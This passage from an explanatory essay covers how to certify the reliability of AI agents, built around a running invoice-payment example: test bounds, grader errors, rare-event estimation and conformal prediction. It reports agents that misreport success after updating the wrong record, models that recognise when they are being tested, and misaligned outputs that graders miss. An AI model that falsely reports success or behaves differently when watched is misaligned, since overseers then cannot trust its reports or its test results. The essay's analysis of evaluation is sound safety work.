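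Tasks can also be related without being identical. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether agents break EU law, has 600 requests, all derived from 60 originals. It runs each request 10 times and adjusts the confidence intervals for the similarity between requests with the same origin. A set of test invoices made by changing the names and amounts on a few templates would need the same adjustment. Agents that work in loops cause a similar problem, because one action affects the next. Zhang and Kang, in *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, note that bounds of this kind become less reliable when interactions are correlated.

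### Errors by the grader

A clean test means the grader found no failures. If the grader catches only 60% of wrong payments, 3,000 clean tests bound the rate of wrong payments at 0.1%/0.6, or about 0.17%. If the grader relies on the supplier record, no number of clean tests can bound the rate of payments to fraudsters' accounts listed in that record.

An agent's closing message is a poor basis for grading the agent. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims, and checked the final state of the database after each attempt. Some agents had updated the wrong record and then reported success. When no such check exists, language models often serve as graders, but Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned system could produce harmful outputs that a grader fails to recognize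 as harmful.

Graders also fail some correct actions. If a grader wrongly fails 1 in 1,000 correct payments, a perfect agent would get about three failures in 3,000 tests, and the company could claim only an upper bound of 0.26% on the agent's failure rate.

### Long tasks and repeated success

If an agent gets each step of a task right 99.9% of the time, independently of the other steps, and one failed step ruins the task, then it will complete a 100-step task about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). To complete the task 99.9% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.999% of the time.

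The invoice agent might take five steps per payment: read the invoice, find the order, look up the account, check for an earlier payment and instruct the bank. If the error rate of each step is at most 0.1%, up to 0.5% of payments could be wrong, or 50 a month. Steps aren't usually independent, since an agent may notice and repair a mistake or carry it into later steps. Testing complete payments is therefore safer than multiplying the success rates of steps.

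A related measure, pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. For a task with success probability ρ, pass^k equals ρᵏ. If an agent pays one supplier's monthly invoice correctly 99% of the time, it has an 89% chance of paying all twelve correctly in a year.

To estimate pass^k from N trials with c successes, testers calculate the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded:

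C(c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from N. With 18 successes in 20 trials and k = 5, this gives 55%. Raising the observed rate to the fifth power gives 59%, and Milletarì and Kundu explain that this shortcut is too high on average.

Li and colleagues gave each model 20 trials at each task. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of trials, and on 47.5% of the tasks it succeeded all 20 times. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have done so on only about 0.03% of them. Claude Opus 5 therefore handles nearly half of these tasks very consistently and fails often on the rest. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of trials but managed all 20 on only 17.6% of the tasks. By the zero-failure bound, even 20 successes out of 20 are consistent with a failure rate as high as 14% on that task.

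The similarly named pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. For Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, pass@20 was 89%, but it succeeded all 20 times on only 11% of the tasks. Retrying helps a coding agent if tests can reject its bad attempts, but it doesn't help much if an agent's first bad attempt sends $48,000 to a fraudster.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency as one part of reliability. By its measure of outcome consistency, an agent that always fails a task is as consistent as one that always succeeds.

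### The limits of testing

Engineers had this argument about aircraft software long before AI agents existed. In 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion on a ten-hour mission. At that rate, testers would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies. Fixing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement didn't help enough. For six experimental programs, Butler and Finelli calculated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

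Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a person should believe after a test. For someone with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the probability of getting through a further time t after a clean period t₀ is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a period without failures, there is therefore an even chance that the next period of the same length will also have none. The same reasoning applies to payments. An agent that has handled 3,000 test payments without an error has an even chance of getting the next 3,000 right and a 23% chance of getting a whole month of 10,000 right. The chance that it gets the next payment wrong is about 1 in 3,000, assuming that nothing distinguishes that payment from the test cases.

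Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. A flight computer handles ten inputs a second, so testers can't easily run it faster than it runs in real use. The invoice agent handles about one payment every four minutes. If a test takes a minute, 1,000 copies of the agent could run three million tests in 50 hours.

The harder part would be finding three million different, realistic invoices and grading the results correctly. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe more generally that once cheap computing lets testers run enormous numbers of tests, the main doubt is whether the test equipment and the grader are right.

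### Starting from other evidence

One reply to the 1993 argument is that nobody has to start from ignorance. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from an expert's stated confidence and derives a deliberately cautious claim from it.

For example, an expert might be 99% sure that the invoice agent's failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. In the worst case, the other 1% is the probability that the agent always fails, so before any testing the next payment has about a 1% chance of being wrong. But an agent that always fails can't pass any test. After 3,000 clean tests, the worst case is a failure rate of roughly 1 in 3,000, which the tests could have missed. The chance that the next payment is wrong then falls to about 1 in 89,000, compared with 1 in 3,000 for someone who had only the test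 results.

Nearly all of that improvement comes from the expert's confidence, so it matters whether anyone could justify that confidence. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a developer's record could justify it. If a method has worked n times out of n, someone who started with no opinion should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of working next time. Nine reliable versions of an agent would justify only 91% confidence in the tenth. Even that assumes the tenth version is similar to the others, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs. This objection seems at least as strong for language models, which developers can retrain without being able to list what changed.

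Proofs can justify stronger confidence before testing, but for narrower claims. In their later article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that evidence that a program has no bugs supports a probability that the program is perfect, rather than any particular low failure rate. If the agent can pay only accounts on a fixed list, for example, the company needs few or no tests to rule out invented accounts, but it still needs tests to learn how often the agent picks the wrong payee.

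### Extrapolating from rare behavior

Another reply is to get more information from each test. A language model may answer a request safely once and harmfully later. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. The model complied with 1.6% when it answered each request once, always using the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it complied at least once with 74%.

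*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such hidden probabilities to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test.

1. They estimate the probability p that each test request produces the unwanted behavior.
2. They convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of how rare such a request is.
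4. They extend the line to estimate the worst request among a much larger number.

The line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods. In tests of whether models would give dangerous chemical or biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual risk in 86% of cases. Their forecasts of the worst request were too low 34% of the time. The method also relies on only ten data points, and the requests in use have to come from the same distribution as those in the test.

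Angell and colleagues instead make failures more common and then correct for the change, a method called importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activations to produce an unsafe version and sample responses from it. They then weight each harmful response by the original model's probability of giving it, divided by the unsafe version's probability. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful response 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

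In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter the model's weights to estimate the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion. In the setting where their estimates were easiest to verify, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, even counting the computation used to train the altered model. They checked it only on two small models, the larger with 2.6 billion parameters. On the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were typically off by no more than a factor of about 16.

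Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid altered models. They sample only from the original model and give more of the budget to partly written responses that look likely to end in the failure. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, find that the rarest failures remain difficult to estimate because existing estimators can be biased or return zero for events that do happen. A developer could easily take an estimate of zero to mean that the failure never happens.

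These results weaken the 1993 argument where failures come from a model's own randomness, at least for people who can alter the model. They help less when failures come from the input. Angell and colleagues found that an innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful response, in one case for Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A precise failure rate for one invoice may therefore be a poor guide to the failure rate for the next.

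### From the test to real payments

To apply a test result to real payments, the company has to assume that the test cases resemble the real ones. Milletarì and Kundu give an example of an agent that succeeds on 20% of one kind of task and 80% of another. If three quarters of the tasks are the harder kind, it succeeds 35% of the time. Reversing the mix would raise that to 65% with no change in the agent. More attempts at the same tasks can't correct a wrong mix. Measured differences can be just as large. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of retail trials and 8% of car insurance trials.

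A representative test can contain very few of the cases that matter most. A random sample of 3,000 of the month's payments would contain only about 12 of the 40 that follow a change of bank details. Twelve tests without a failure put an upper bound of 22% on the failure rate for such payments, so a perfect score on all 3,000 is weak evidence about the $48,000 payment. To lower that bound to 1%, the company would need 299 tests on payments with changed bank details, all without a failure. Those test cases would also have to resemble future fraud attempts, and fraudsters can change their methods after the test.

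The agent must also behave in use as it did under test. Even an unchanged model may act differently if it can tell a test from real work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, reports that in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model said it suspected it was being tested. Earlier that year, Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated an evaluation as more likely to be a test than it rated a real case 83% of the time, compared with 92% for their human baseline. There is little reason to expect newer models to be worse at this.

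If a model recognizes a test but acts as it would have anyway, the result is still valid. Test results can't show whether it would have, because they contain only its behavior under test. If the invoice agent voiced suspicion in 13% of 3,000 clean tests, the company could discard those and still claim a bound of 0.11% from the other 2,610, but it would have to assume that the remaining tests were representative and that the agent had no unvoiced suspicions. If the agent recognized every test, the bound would apply only to its behavior when tested, and another 3,000 tests of the same kind wouldn't help. A random audit of real payments avoids this problem, but it finds errors only after the money has been paid.

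## What does a conformal guarantee promise?

Conformal prediction lets a company choose an error rate and then changes the agent's output to meet it, whereas a test measures how often the agent is wrong. When the agent is unsure, it returns several possible answers instead of one, and labelled past cases determine how many. The guarantee holds whether the model is good or bad, but it is an average over many cases and can fail when new cases differ from the past ones.

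### Ninety-nine past payments

Many suppliers have several bank accounts on file, such as an old one, a new one and one for a foreign subsidiary. Suppose the invoice agent gives each account a probability of being the right one to pay. The company has 99 past payments for which auditors have established the right account, and it wants the agent to produce a shortlist that includes the right account 90% of the time. The standard procedure is split conformal prediction, which *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces to a 2005 book by Vovk and colleagues.

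1. For each past payment, compute a score for the right account: 1 minus the probability the agent gave it. A high score means that the right answer was a surprise to the agent.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. With n calibration cases and an allowed error rate α, the position to take is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
3. For a new payment, keep every account whose score is at or below the threshold.

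If the threshold is 0.7, the agent keeps every account with a probability of at least 30%. It keeps one account if the probabilities are 85%, 10% and 5%, and two if they are 50%, 40% and 10%. The answers it keeps are called a prediction set.

The proof of coverage, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) reproduce in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, needs only ranks. Add the score of the new payment's right account to the 99 past scores, and assume there are no ties. If the 100 payments are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. At rank 90 or lower, at most 89 past scores lie below it, so it is under the threshold and the set includes the right account. At rank 91 or higher, at least 90 past scores lie below it, and the set leaves the right account out. The chance of inclusion is therefore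 exactly 90 in 100. For other values of n and α,

1 − α ≤ P(the set includes the right answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The lower limit also holds when scores tie.

This argument does not depend on the model's accuracy. A poor model gives correct answers high scores, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger. Too few calibration cases have a similar effect, as they did for the monitor. With a 90% target and fewer than nine cases, the threshold is infinite and the agent has to keep every account. A 99.9% target needs at least 999 cases for a finite threshold.

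### What the 90% refers to

In this guarantee, both the 99 calibration payments and the new payment are random draws. If the company repeated the whole procedure many times, with fresh payments each time, the set would include the right account in 90% of the repetitions.

As with the monitor's threshold, the company calibrates only once, and the coverage it gets may be above or below that average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the distribution of that coverage for independent cases. With 99 calibration cases, a 90% target and no ties, it is Beta(90, 10), which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. About one calibration set in 17 would give coverage below 85%. The guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, and the lower tail determines how often a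 company gets a threshold with coverage well below the target. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls below 1 percentage point.

Even if the threshold's coverage were exactly 90%, the chance that a particular set includes the right account can differ from 90%. A set that contains every account on file is certain to include the right one if it is on file. If four accounts each get 25%, none reaches the 30% cutoff, so the set is empty and certain to leave the right one out. The overseer could reasonably put the chance at 90% before looking at the invoice, but may have a better estimate after looking at it.

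Errors can also cluster. If the sets included the right account for 90.3% of ordinary payments but only 10% of the 40 that follow a change of bank details, coverage for the month would still be about 90%. This average is called marginal coverage. Conditional coverage, which would hold for each case or group of cases, is harder to guarantee.

### Removing claims from an answer

A written answer has no short list of alternatives to choose from, so Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, shorten the answer instead. A program splits the answer into claims, gives each a confidence score, and removes those below a threshold. To set the threshold, people label the claims in a set of calibration answers as true or false, which shows how high the threshold must be for each answer to keep only true claims. A quantile of those values becomes the threshold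 for new answers. With a 90% target, the claims left in a new answer are all true at least 90% of the time.

An empty answer contains no false claims, so a filter can meet the target by deleting almost everything. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, measured this on medical answers. The basic filter kept 2% of the claims at a 90% target and 6% at an 80% target. One reason is that the most convincing false claim in each calibration answer determines that answer's score, so a few confident mistakes can push the threshold very high.

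Their own method kept 50% of the claims at the same 90% coverage. It combines probability estimates from three language models and sets separate thresholds for different groups of answers. It keeps claims in order from most to least likely, multiplying their probabilities, and stops before the product falls below the threshold. For claims with probabilities of 99%, 98%, 95% and 80%, the products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.74, so a threshold of 0.9 would keep the first three. The full rule also randomizes at the cutoff.

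Deleting claims can also break an argument. An agent might write that an order was for 40 units, that each unit cost $1,200, and that the company therefore owes $48,000. If the filter removes the price, the conclusion may still be true, but the reader can no longer see why. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

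### Acting when one answer remains

An agent can use a prediction set to decide when to ask a person. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), several language models debate a question, and a program combines their probabilities into one prediction set. The system acts on the set if it contains one option. If it contains more, the system passes them to a person, who can decide more quickly than by starting from the full list.

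The coverage guarantee is an average over sets of all sizes, so the rule does not ensure that 90% of the automatic actions are right. As in the earlier example where the agent paid only the invoices it rated as safe, all the errors could fall among the payments it makes automatically. If only one account remains in the set for 70% of payments, up to one in seven of those payments could go to the wrong account. The rule also detects only uncertainty. If the agent assigns the new account a 95% probability because the supplier record lists it as current, only that account remains and the agent pays the $48,000.

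A guarantee can also exclude the hardest cases by definition. Si, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, train a program to choose between a cheap model's answer, an expensive model's answer and another round of work. The program cut costs by up to 30% compared with other cost-saving methods while meeting its coverage target. But a question counts as covered if the program's set of answers includes the right one or if no sequence of choices could have produced it. If the two models can't reach the right answer to 40% of questions, the program can meet a 90% guarantee with sets that include the right answer for only half of all questions.

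### Certifying an agent by asking it again

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) applies the method to agents whose internal probabilities are hidden. The program samples ten answers to each question, groups those that mean the same thing and ranks the groups by frequency. A person then checks the answers for a calibration batch, which Mouzouni says can be as small as 50 to 100 questions. Each question's score is the rank of its first acceptable answer, or infinity if none of the ten is acceptable. If the conformal threshold is 2, the prediction set for a new question contains the two most frequent answers.

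Mouzouni also reduces the result to one number, the reliability level:

(calibration questions whose most frequent answer is right) / (n + 1)

GPT-4.1 got 94.6% on GSM8K, the set of easier math problems, or 474 right answers out of 500. The smaller GPT-4.1-nano got 89.8% on GSM8K and 66.5% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

The reliability level is better read as an estimate of how often the most frequent answer will be right than as a lower bound, which is how Mouzouni describes it. If an agent's most frequent answer is truly right 90% of the time and a person checks 100 questions, the reliability level will exceed 90% about 45% of the time. An exact 95% lower confidence bound for 474 right answers out of 500 is about 93%.

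The prediction sets themselves missed their 90% target on three of five benchmarks. These are the results for GPT-4.1.

| Benchmark | Coverage | Questions with no right answer in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (general questions) | 97.6% | 0.5% |
| GSM8K (school math) | 95.6% | 2.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 83.8% | 15.2% |
| BigBench (film recommendations) | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 70.7% | 26.8% |

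The theorem still holds. When more than 10% of the questions are too hard for the agent, a 90% guarantee requires an infinite threshold, meaning a set of all possible answers, but the sets in the experiment could contain only answers the agent had given. Among questions that GPT-4.1 answered correctly at least once, coverage was at least 96.7%, so Mouzouni attributes the shortfall to the model's ability rather than to the calibration. That is fair, but a user can't tell in advance which questions the agent can't solve, and the sets the user receives still contain the correct answer less than 90% of the time.

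Repeating such questions doesn't help. Mouzouni shows that repetition makes the most frequent answer more dependable when the agent is right more than half the time, but can make a systematic mistake look more certain. If the supplier record contains a fraudster's account number, an agent that reads the record ten times will probably give that number every time.

### Limiting how far a new agent departs from an old one

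The methods so far adjust an answer. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, adjust how often an agent takes each action. They start with a safe policy, meaning a way of acting whose risk is known to be acceptable, and a new policy that should perform better but hasn't yet been used. The method blends the two by capping how much more likely an action can become:

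blended probability ∝ min(new probability, β × old probability)

Suppose that, for a certain kind of invoice, the old agent pays without asking 2% of the time and the new agent does so 40% of the time. Both otherwise hold the payment. With β = 5, the cap reduces the new agent's 40% to 10% and leaves its 60% for holding unchanged. Rescaled to total 100%, these give a blended agent that pays 14% of the time. A very small β reproduces the old agent, and a very large one reproduces the new agent.

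To choose β, the method starts at the safe end and tries larger values in turn. For each value, it uses importance sampling, described in the previous section, to reweight the old agent's recorded mistakes by how much more or less often the blended agent would take the same actions. It adds an allowance for the worst possible result on the next case and stops before the estimated risk exceeds the target α. If the company instead estimated the risk of every blend and picked the boldest one that looked safe, it would tend to pick one whose risk it had underestimated.

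For losses between 0 and 1, the theorem states that

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, 1 − α) × ε

where ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration case replaces another. The extra term is small for a loose target but can dominate a strict one. With α = 20% and ε = 1%, the bound is 20.8%. With α = 1%, it is about 2%, or twice the target. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the experiments use approximations.

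Prinster and colleagues ran three main experiments. In the first, on medical answers, a related method that tunes a claim filter kept the share of false claims at or below each target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives. In the second, a program chose which data to learn from. The blended policy kept constraint violations at the 20% target on three datasets while prediction error fell. In the third, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulation of molecular design. Without control, over 80% of its proposals became infeasible. Control kept that share down, and targets above 60% slightly improved the best results because the model wasted fewer attempts.

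Those tolerances are far too loose for payments, where the company might accept one error in 1,000. Prinster and colleagues also say their guarantee is more useful for decisions about deploying a policy than for judging whether a particular action is safe. The company could use it to decide how much freedom to give a new version of the invoice agent, but not to approve the $48,000 payment.

### When the new cases are different

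All these guarantees need calibration cases that represent the new ones, or a known correction for the difference. When Noh and colleagues calibrated their claim filter on easier medical questions and used it on harder ones, coverage fell to between 82% and 88%, depending on the group, against a target of 90%. Resampling the calibration data to resemble the new questions brought coverage back to between 89% and 94%, but in one group it also reduced the share of claims kept from 55% to 27%.

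Coverage can also fall when the questions stay the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated four open models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then added a made-up conversation to the same kinds of questions. Coverage fell from 90.0% to 73.9% when the other participants in the conversation all gave the same wrong answer, and rose to about 94% when they disagreed with one another or agreed on the right answer.

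Coverage falls because calibration fixes the threshold, and the conversation then changes the probability the model gives to the right answer. In one run, this pushed the right answer out of the set for 19.8% of the cases and brought it in for 3.2%, a net loss of 16.6 points. Something similar could happen if the company calibrated an invoice agent on invoices alone and then let it read email threads in which several people vouch for a new account.

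Reweighting doesn't fix this, because it corrects for a change in the mix of questions, and here the mix hasn't changed. Separate thresholds for each model helped only partly, with coverage at 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 72% for Llama-3.1-8B and 74% for Mistral-7B, while Gemma-2-9B stayed at 90%. These models are small and old, so the figures may not carry over to current ones. Size alone didn't prevent the drop, though, since coverage for the larger Qwen2.5-32B fell to 63%.

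Hu and Su also tested the rule from *From Debate to Decision*. They looked at cases where the conversation had changed the four models' combined first choice from right to wrong. In 12% of these, only the wrong answer remained in the set, so the system would have acted on it without asking anyone. For Qwen2.5-32B alone, the figure was 71%.

Calibrating on answers given under the same pressure restored 90% coverage by enlarging the average set from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. The system could then act by itself in only 3.6% of cases, compared with 44.6% before any pressure. The company would also have to know in advance what kind of pressure to calibrate for.

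### Tasks with several steps

An agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones, so the steps within a task are generally not exchangeable. Guarantees for separate steps also don't combine into a guarantee for the task. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show this with a coin toss. If both steps of a two-step task succeed on heads and fail on tails, each step succeeds half the time, and so does the task. If instead the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, each step still succeeds half the time, but the task always fails. An agent that reported 50% confidence at every step would be perfectly calibrated in both cases, but multiplying the two figures would give the task a 25% chance of success, when the true chances are 50% and 0%.

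The chances of missing the right option can add up across steps, as the step error rates did in the previous section. If each of the invoice agent's five prediction sets includes the right option 90% of the time, all five could include it for as few as 50% of payments. Requiring 98% at each step would guarantee at least 90% overall, but the sets would be larger.

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) describes a less wasteful method, PASC, which treats the whole task as one case. For each past payment, the company would compute the score of the right option at every step and keep only the highest. With 99 such scores, it would use the 90th smallest as the threshold at every step. If complete payments are exchangeable, all five sets include the right option for at least 90% of payments, regardless of how the steps depend on one another.

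This method requires a correct answer for every step of every calibration task. Lin and colleagues note that such labels are often unavailable, partly because whether a step succeeded can depend on later events. The calibration tasks must also have run the way new ones will. If the agent now stops to ask an employee whenever two accounts remain, the employee's reply can change the steps that follow. The company would then have to calibrate again on payments that included those interruptions.

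## Can a guarantee about the average be made to hold for one case?

Suppose 500 of the month's 10,000 payments go to new suppliers. If the agent's shortlist omits the right account for all 500 and includes it for the other 9,500, its marginal coverage is 95%. A new supplier would want conditional coverage, meaning a 95% chance given everything the company knows about that payment. No useful method can guarantee that without assumptions about how payments behave. The company can get guarantees for groups of payments, but it has to decide in advance which groups matter.

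*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example. A doctor gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, such as 10 to 15 mmHg. With 95% marginal coverage, the range could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as it was right often enough for older patients.

### Why no method can promise it for every case

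Vladimir Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved the impossibility result. If a method guarantees 95% coverage for almost every combination of features, whatever the distribution of the data, then its ranges for a quantity such as blood pressure must have infinite expected length, except at combinations common enough to recur. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the same limit from hypothesis testing theory.

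Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, explain why. When features vary continuously, no past case has exactly the same features as the new one. The company has never seen another invoice with this supplier, amount, date and wording, and to learn from similar invoices it must assume that similar invoices have similar outcomes. Without that assumption, a method has to allow for the possibility that this exact invoice is an exception, which no amount of past data can rule out.

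An agent can meet the guarantee in a useless way. It could randomly list every account on file 95% of the time and none the other 5%. If the right account is on file, every payment has exactly 95% coverage, but the shortlist contains no information about which account to pay.

A natural compromise is to ignore very small groups and ask for 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. One way to get this is to raise the marginal coverage:

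10% × 5% = 0.5%

Because the groups aren't specified in advance, a guarantee that the miss rate is at most 5% in any tenth of the cases has to hold for the worst tenth. A method with 99.5% marginal coverage meets this guarantee. It misses at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if every miss falls in the same tenth, that tenth has a miss rate of at most 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that, when features vary continuously, no method can meet the guarantee with substantially shorter ranges.

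Smaller groups make this much harder. The 40 payments that follow a change of bank details are 0.4% of the month's total. To cover every group of that size at 95%, the company would need 99.98% marginal coverage, which requires at least 4,999 labelled payments to get a finite threshold.

### Groups named in advance

The problem is much easier if the company specifies its groups before calibrating. It can then run the conformal procedure separately on each group. For 95% coverage among payments that follow a change of bank details, it needs at least 19 labelled payments of that kind, which would take about two weeks to collect. If a payment belongs to several specified groups, Barber and colleagues' method uses the most conservative of those groups' thresholds.

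The company can name only a limited number of groups. Barber and colleagues measure the complexity of a collection of groups by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the groups can divide in every possible way. The method works well if the VC dimension is small compared with the number of past cases in the smallest group, but if it exceeds roughly twice the total number of past cases, no method does better than the 99.5% approach.

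*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) extends this idea from groups to weights. The company chooses a family of weight functions, and the method ensures that, for each of them,

average of (weight × miss) / average weight ≤ 5%

where "miss" is 1 if the shortlist omits the right account and 0 otherwise. A group is the special case in which members have weight 1 and everyone else has weight 0. If the weight is the invoice amount, the guarantee limits the share of *money*, rather than of payments, for which the shortlist omits the right account. The $48,000 payment then counts as much as 480 payments of $100. This seems closer to what a company cares about, though the result is still an average. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that computing each set can require a costly optimization.

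Lee and Ren's method handles much broader families of weights, but it guarantees a low weighted miss rate only for most members of the family.

### Thresholds that adapt to the prompt

Someone who doesn't know which groups matter can train a program to learn which prompts are hard. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, tried this on a claim filter like the one in the previous section. They asked models to write about eight kinds of subject and aimed for 80% of the filtered answers to contain no false claims. With a single threshold for Gemma-3 12B, the figure was 65% for artworks and 88% for movies. They then trained a small network to predict a suitable threshold from the prompt and used it to rescale the scores before calibrating. This brought all eight categories to between 78%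 and 81%, even though the network was not given the category labels.

The guarantee covers only the overall 80%. The even results across categories are an experimental finding and might not hold for a category the network has rarely seen. Both versions of the filter also removed about 80% or more of the claims in nearly every category.

Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, used the weighted approach on school math problems. They drew five answers to each problem from Llama-3-8B, had another model score them, and aimed to keep at least one right answer 95% of the time. With a single threshold, they kept a right answer about 80% of the time in the worst of five difficulty groups. A threshold that varied with difficulty raised this to 88% and cut the average number of answers kept from 4.7 to 2.4.

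That is an improvement but still below 95%. The theorem applies to weights that vary smoothly with difficulty, not to each of the five groups separately. A much simpler rule that kept a single answer to every problem reached 87% coverage in its worst group, so most of the gain didn't require the new method.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) measures what must be given up to provide a guarantee for every named group. The models could decline to answer, and the target was an error rate of at most 10% among the questions they answered. A single threshold broke this limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of easy and hard questions changed. The new method sets a threshold for each group and divides the permitted 5% chance of choosing a threshold that breaks the limit among the groups, so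 with five groups, each gets 1%.

When the mix of school science questions stayed the same, this method kept two of the three models within the limit in all 500 trials. But the share of questions answered fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen3-4B, and from 70% to about 48% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a harder set of questions, Qwen3-4B declined to answer any. These are small models, and a stronger model's answer rate would probably fall less.

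By the same arithmetic, the company needs 459 payments without an error in each of five groups to guarantee, with 95% confidence overall, an error rate of at most 1% in every group. Forty payments a month follow a change of bank details, so it would take nearly a year to collect enough for that group.

### One payment, many groups

None of these methods specifies which groups to use. Suppose auditors have checked every payment from an earlier month, with the results below. The $48,000 payment belongs to every group listed.

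| Group | Payments | Wrong | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All payments | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Over $40,000 | 250 | 2 | 0.8% |
| After a change of bank details | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| After a change, to a supplier of at least five years' standing | 16 | 1 | 6% |
| After a change, to such a supplier, over $40,000 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Each rate is correct for its group. The last group most resembles the $48,000 payment, but it contains only one past payment, which is consistent with a failure rate as high as 95%. Narrower groups resemble the payment more closely but contain fewer cases, and the narrowest possible group contains only the payment itself. The same obstacle makes conditional coverage impossible.

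*On Individual Risk* (2014) discusses the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. Mortality data can supply a rate for people who share some of Sam's characteristics, but the rate depends on which characteristics someone picks, and no one else shares all of them. Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class in 1949. In medicine, Stern (2010) reports in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* that valid prediction methods can give the same patient very different risks.

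Philosophers disagree about how serious the problem is. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that it isn't really a problem, because people can choose a prediction method that guarantees accurate rates on the sets that interest them. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) questions whether accurate group rates can give a score a fixed meaning for each individual. Anyone who knew the right group for each person could look up that group's rate and wouldn't need the score.

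For the invoice agent, the first view seems good enough in practice, because the company only has to decide whether to hold the payment. But the difficulty lies in choosing "the sets that interest them." The company should pay attention to changes of bank details because it knows how the fraud works, which it did not learn from the table.

Data can still rule out some answers. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that anyone can compare a model's average prediction for a large group with what happened, even though an individual probability can't be measured. The eight errors would refute a model that gave each of the 40 payments a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

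### Frequencies in court

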